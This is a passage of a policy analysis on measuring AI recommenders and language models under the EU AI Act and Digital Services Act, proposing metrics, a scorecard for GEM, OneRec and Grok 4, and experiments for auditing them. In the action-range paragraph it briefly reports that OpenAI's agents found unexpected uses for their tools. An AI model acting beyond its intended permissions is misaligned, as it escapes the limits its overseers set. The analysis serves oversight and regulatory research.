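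Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to a recommender that trains continuously, because unless someone resets the count, it will eventually pass any threshold, even if it never improves. In the base case, GEM passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 57 days, and OneRec's cluster passes it after about 22 months.

Counting FLOP per year would avoid this and would be as easy to forecast as a language model's figure. It would still work as the first filter Heim and Koessler describe. But Hooker's objection is stronger for recommenders, because so much of a year's compute goes into replacing outdated knowledge.

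Regulators would also have to decide when a continuously trained model becomes a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. If regulators applied this rule to OneRec and counted training to convergence as the original compute, Kuaishou would have a new model about every two days.

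The rule matters more for language models that learn from live users, such as Cursor's, because Cursor built on another company's model. If a company can't find out how much compute the original model took, and the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### How the Digital Services Act treats feeds

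The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, regardless of how they train their recommenders. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that these services have the most potential to affect their users.

These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and algorithms. The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) lists the risks, which include illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental wellbeing, elections and public security. The companies must also describe the main factors in their recommenders and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Independent researchers can apply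 for data to study systemic risks, and since October 2025 they have been able to request non-public data.

The Commission has begun to enforce these rules. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. On 6 November 2026, it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission objects that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more such videos the feed recommends. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators concluded that it hadn't analysed them properly or taken adequate precautions.

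*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the preliminary finding against TikTok as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged an engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still contest the finding, and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. An AI-generated news summary, AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026), lists earlier preliminary findings from 2026 about addictive design and the protection of minors.

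User numbers are easy to count and hard to dispute, and they identify systems whose small effects could add up across many people. But they don't show whether a feed is well designed, and a service with fewer than 45 million users can still do serious harm. Regulators also rely heavily on the companies for evidence. The Commission's first report on systemic risks used data supplied by the platforms, as Agence Europe noted in *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*.

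"Systemic risk" means different things in the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA doesn't define the term, while the AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, as CMPF, a media research centre, points out. The Commission's examples under the AI Act include loss of control over a model, which isn't among the DSA's categories. A feed that harms people only because it reaches so many of them could therefore count as a systemic risk under the DSA but not under the AI Act.

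ChatGPT now falls under the DSA's strictest rules too. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. If a platform builds an AI model into a very large service, the DSA's risk rules apply, and *Recital 118* of the AI Act presumes that the matching AI Act duties are met unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

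In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, copy published by the Future of Life Institute) also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems that are part of very large platforms. The Commission is therefore well placed to ask both kinds of company for the same measurements.

### Nine candidate measures

The table lists measures that a regulator could ask for, what each one requires, and the risk it helps to assess.

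| Measure | Unit | Data needed | Who has the data | Relevant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised compute | FLOP per year | number of chips, their speed, how fully and how long they are used | the company, or a cloud provider that rents it chips | capabilities that nobody has tested |
| Information from feedback | bits per year | number of labels and how predictable they are | the company | very accurate targeting of individuals |
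| Update delay | minutes | times of users' actions and of the first predictions they affect | the company | errors that spread before anyone checks |
| Bits of selection | bits per response | number of candidates, the score and the baseline | the company | exploiting mistakes in a proxy |
| Divergence from a reference policy | nats | how often each system produces each kind of output | the company, or outsiders who sample many outputs | behaviour unlike anything tested |
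| Proxy gap | standard deviations of people's ratings | the system's choices and people's ratings of them | the company, or researchers who run surveys | bad outcomes that score well |
| Performative power | change in behaviour per person | a randomized change to the system | the company, or researchers with a browser extension | influence on users |
| Planning horizon | steps or days | the reward, its discount factor and the criteria for launches | the company | incentives to change users |
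| Action range | a list of possible actions | tools, permissions and network access | the company and its customers | sudden, direct damage |

Companies could make most of these measures look better without making their systems safer.

#### Compute, feedback and delay

A company could keep each model's annualised compute below a threshold by splitting a large model into several smaller ones. It could also report only the small models that serve users and leave out the large model used to train them, which in Meta's case is GEM. Measuring total compute across the whole company would remove the benefit of both.

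FLOP counts also depend on whether they include repeated calculations. Chips sometimes repeat calculations during training because they lack the memory to store the results. Meta describes this as part of the overhead of training GEM. A company could include the repeats to impress investors or exclude them to stay below a threshold.

If regulators measure feedback by counting labels, a platform can inflate the count by logging items that users barely saw. Counting bits is better, but a bad model then appears to receive more information than a good one, because it predicts users' reactions less accurately. A more reliable test is to train a second model without the last month's feedback and see how much worse it predicts new behaviour. This takes extra compute, but it measures what the model learned from the feedback.

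Update delay is harder to misrepresent if companies have to measure it from the user's action to the updated model's first prediction. If they report only the interval between releases, they can leave out the time spent collecting and processing data. A regulator would also need to know how long a recent action takes to reach the model as an input.

The delay also affects how long a safety test stays valid. If a platform updates its recommender every hour, a 30-day audit covers 720 versions, and the system changes again before the report is read. Auditors have to test it repeatedly or examine the training process that produces the versions. A language model with fixed weights is easier to audit in this respect.

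#### Selection and divergence

Bits of selection depend on the number of candidates, which the company controls. A system that picks the best of 512 videos applies 9 bits of selection. If engineers add 7,680 videos that nobody would want to watch, the pool grows to 8,192 and the figure rises to 13 bits, even though the system still picks the same video. A company that wanted a low figure could train its model to produce ten good candidates and pick one of them. The measure is useful for tracking one system over time, as long as its design stays the same, but it is a poor basis for ranking different systems.

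Divergence from a reference policy doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it requires choosing a reference. For a language model, the pretrained model is a natural choice. A recommender has no equivalent, and last year's version may not be able to score this year's videos.

The DSA offers a possible solution, because every very large platform has to provide a feed without profiling. That feed could be the reference for the personalized one. An exact comparison of posts wouldn't work, since the divergence is infinite if the personalized feed shows even one post that the other feed never would. Comparing broader categories avoids this. If politics makes up 10% of the unprofiled feed and 20% of the personalized one, the divergence is:

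0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044 nats

Doubling the share of gardening posts from 10% to 20% gives the same figure. Divergence can show that a system has moved away from its reference, but someone still has to judge whether the move was harmful. A company could also lower the figure by making its unprofiled feed more like the personalized one.

Some companies may not track divergence. Language model developers often penalize it during reinforcement learning, but Kuaishou's engineers removed that penalty from OneRec because they simultaneously train the model to predict what people watch, which keeps it stable (*OneRec Technical Report*).

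#### The goal and its effects

The proxy gap is probably the most informative of the nine measures, because the effect of extra optimization depends heavily on it. It compares what a system chose with what people would have chosen from the same options. Suppose users rate a feed's videos 6 out of 10 on average, and the videos they rate highest from the same pool average 7.5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the gap is 0.75 standard deviations.

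A company's own reward scores can't replace those ratings. Kuaishou's engineers warn that OneRec's scores vary from one period to another as the data stream changes. A higher average score this year may only mean that the videos or the users were different. Scores also differ between companies, while a question such as "Are you glad you saw this?" means roughly the same thing everywhere.

Surveys have their own weaknesses. Companies can choose questions that make them look good, or survey only current users, which misses dissatisfied users who left. They can also train their systems on the answers. The survey then becomes another proxy, and outsiders need different questions to check it. For language models, the raters should include experts, because users may not notice a convincing mistake.

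A system's performative power depends on which behaviour we measure. Kuaishou also tested OneRec in its local services business, where it increased the value of sales by 21% and the number of new buyers by 23%. A company that reported only the 0.54% gain in time spent on its main app would make its influence look very small. Regulators could prevent this by naming the outcomes companies must report before the tests begin.

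When a system uses a discount factor γ, its planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. But a company could truthfully report a one-step horizon and still launch whichever version has the best retention after a month. It would be better to report both the training horizon and the longest-term metric that influences launches. For OneRec, the training horizon is one video and the metric covers seven days.

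Action range has no satisfactory unit, since empowerment doesn't reflect how bad an outcome is. For risk assessment, a more useful measure is a list of what a system can do without a person's approval and how hard each action would be to undo. But systems can find unexpected uses for their tools, as OpenAI's agents did, so testers have to try to make the system do things that aren't on the list.

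### A scorecard for three systems

The scorecard below covers GEM, OneRec and Grok 4. Grok 4 was a frontier language model when xAI released it in 2025, and its compute is better known than that of newer models. "Undisclosed" means there is no public figure and too little information to estimate one.

| Measure | GEM | OneRec | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised compute | about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year (estimate) | about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year (estimate) | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one model (estimate) |
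| Information from feedback | undisclosed | at most 13 trillion bits a year from watch times (estimate) | undisclosed |
| Update delay | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Bits of selection | undisclosed | 9, by the reward model's ranking | undisclosed |
| Divergence from a reference policy | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Proxy gap | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
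| Performative power | at least 5% of conversions on Instagram | at least 0.54% of time in the main app and 21% of local service sales | undisclosed |
| Planning horizon | undisclosed | one video in training, seven days in launch tests | undisclosed |
| Action range | scoring existing advertisements | choosing existing videos | writing text and code, and using tools |

Sixteen of the 27 cells are empty, including the entire row for the proxy gap. Some of the filled cells are also weak. The figures for performative power are only minimums, and the one for GEM assumes that Meta measured it in a randomized test.

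The order of the systems depends on the row. Grok 4 is well ahead on compute and can do many more things. But OneRec had a larger measured effect on purchases than GEM, with around a twelfth of the compute. That comparison is rough because the two tests measured different kinds of purchase and replaced different older systems, but it still shows that ranking systems by FLOP doesn't predict their order by effect. Both recommenders would probably rank ahead of Grok 4 on update delay if xAI leaves the model's weights fixed after release, as most developers do.

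### Why one total would be misleading

If a regulator combined the rows into one score, the result would depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Suppose compute counts for up to ten points. If points are proportional to FLOP and Grok 4 gets ten, OneRec gets 0.1. If points instead rise evenly with each factor of ten between 10²⁰ and 10²⁷ FLOP, Grok 4 gets 9.6 and OneRec gets 6.8. The same evidence therefore gives a difference of 9.9 points on the first scale and 2.8 on the second.

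A total also lets a low score offset a high one. If a feed scores 2 for action range and 9 for reach, and an agent scores 9 and 2, both average 5.5 with equal weights. The feed needs long experiments on its users, while the agent needs limits on its tools, but a regulator who saw only the averages would have no reason to treat them differently. A 60% weight on reach would put the feed ahead by 6.2 to 4.8, and a 60% weight on action range would reverse the order.

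Undisclosed values make the problem worse. If they count as zero, a company can lower its total by publishing less. If they count as the maximum, companies have a reason to disclose, but the totals then mostly measure secrecy. Hooker's proposed index could still help regulators decide which systems to examine first, if they publish its components and can act on a high value for any one.

### What companies would need to disclose

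Four disclosures would fill many of the empty cells.

The first measure is FLOP per year, for each large model and for the whole company, reported with the number format and how repeated calculations are counted. Meta would only have to add the number and type of GPUs to what it has already published about GEM. That would narrow the estimate's range from more than thirtyfold to about 2.3-fold, with most of the remaining uncertainty coming from utilization and the share of time spent training. This range would be narrow enough, since Epoch AI gives its highest confidence label to estimates that are accurate within a factor of three.

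Companies should also publish the median and slowest update delays, measured from a user's action. A regulator needs these to decide how often to repeat its tests. Sona's engineers have already published such figures, so the measurement is practical.

The third disclosure is the full definition of the reward, including the weights, the time horizon and the metrics used to decide launches. Kuaishou published the formula for training OneRec's reward model, but it named only some of the reactions included and gave none of their weights. An outsider can't tell whether a comment counts twice as much as a like or 20 times as much. X's release of its weights shows that a large platform can publish them, although spammers may find them useful too. A company worried about spam could give the weights to regulators and vetted researchers first.

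Companies should state how many candidates their system compares for each response, which score it uses to choose among them, and which actions it can take without approval. A language-model developer could report how many answers it samples and which tools it connects to the model, without revealing how it trained the model.

### Experiments that would fill the remaining gaps

Companies can disclose figures for the proxy-gap row only if someone has measured the gap. The most useful experiment for a recommender would vary the strength of selection and measure how people rate the results. Kuaishou could repeat its live test with 32, 128 and 512 candidates and ask random users in each group to rate what they saw. If ratings rose from 32 to 128 candidates and then fell at 512 while the reward score kept rising, the company would have found the point where increasing the reward score stops improving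 ratings.

The test wouldn't need many people by a platform's standards. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a common rule is:

answers per group ≈ 16/d²

Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 6,400 responses per group. If one person in 100 responds, the company has to ask 640,000 people in each group. Developers of language models could run the same experiment by varying how many answers their system compares and having experts rate the selected answers without knowing that number.

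The other experiment is a long-running holdout, in which a random group of users keeps an older or simpler version of a system while everyone else gets the new ones. Kuaishou's test of OneRec covered 5% of its traffic for one week, but a holdout could last for years and show whether small effects accumulate. Very large platforms could conveniently give this group the unprofiled feed that the DSA already requires them to maintain.

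If a platform with 400 million users put 0.1% of them in the holdout, and a tenth of that group answered a yearly survey, the company would get 40,000 answers a year. Comparing these with answers from an equally large group using the normal feed would be enough to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, much smaller than the eight-week covert persuasion experiment could detect. The company could also compare time spent, purchases and return visits, which it already records for everyone.

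The holdout should include new users from their first day, because switching X's algorithm on for people had a much larger effect than switching it off. People should be free to leave the holdout, but the analysis must still count them in their original group, since those who leave may be the ones the feed affects most. For a chatbot, the holdout group could use a version without memory or without training on users' ratings. Comparing this group with users of the normal version would show whether memory or that training changes people's opinions or habits over several years.

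Researchers can't use the DSA to order a holdout experiment, because it gives them access only to data a platform already has. They could request the results of past A/B tests, including tests of changes that never launched, but a new holdout would need the company's agreement or pressure from a regulator.
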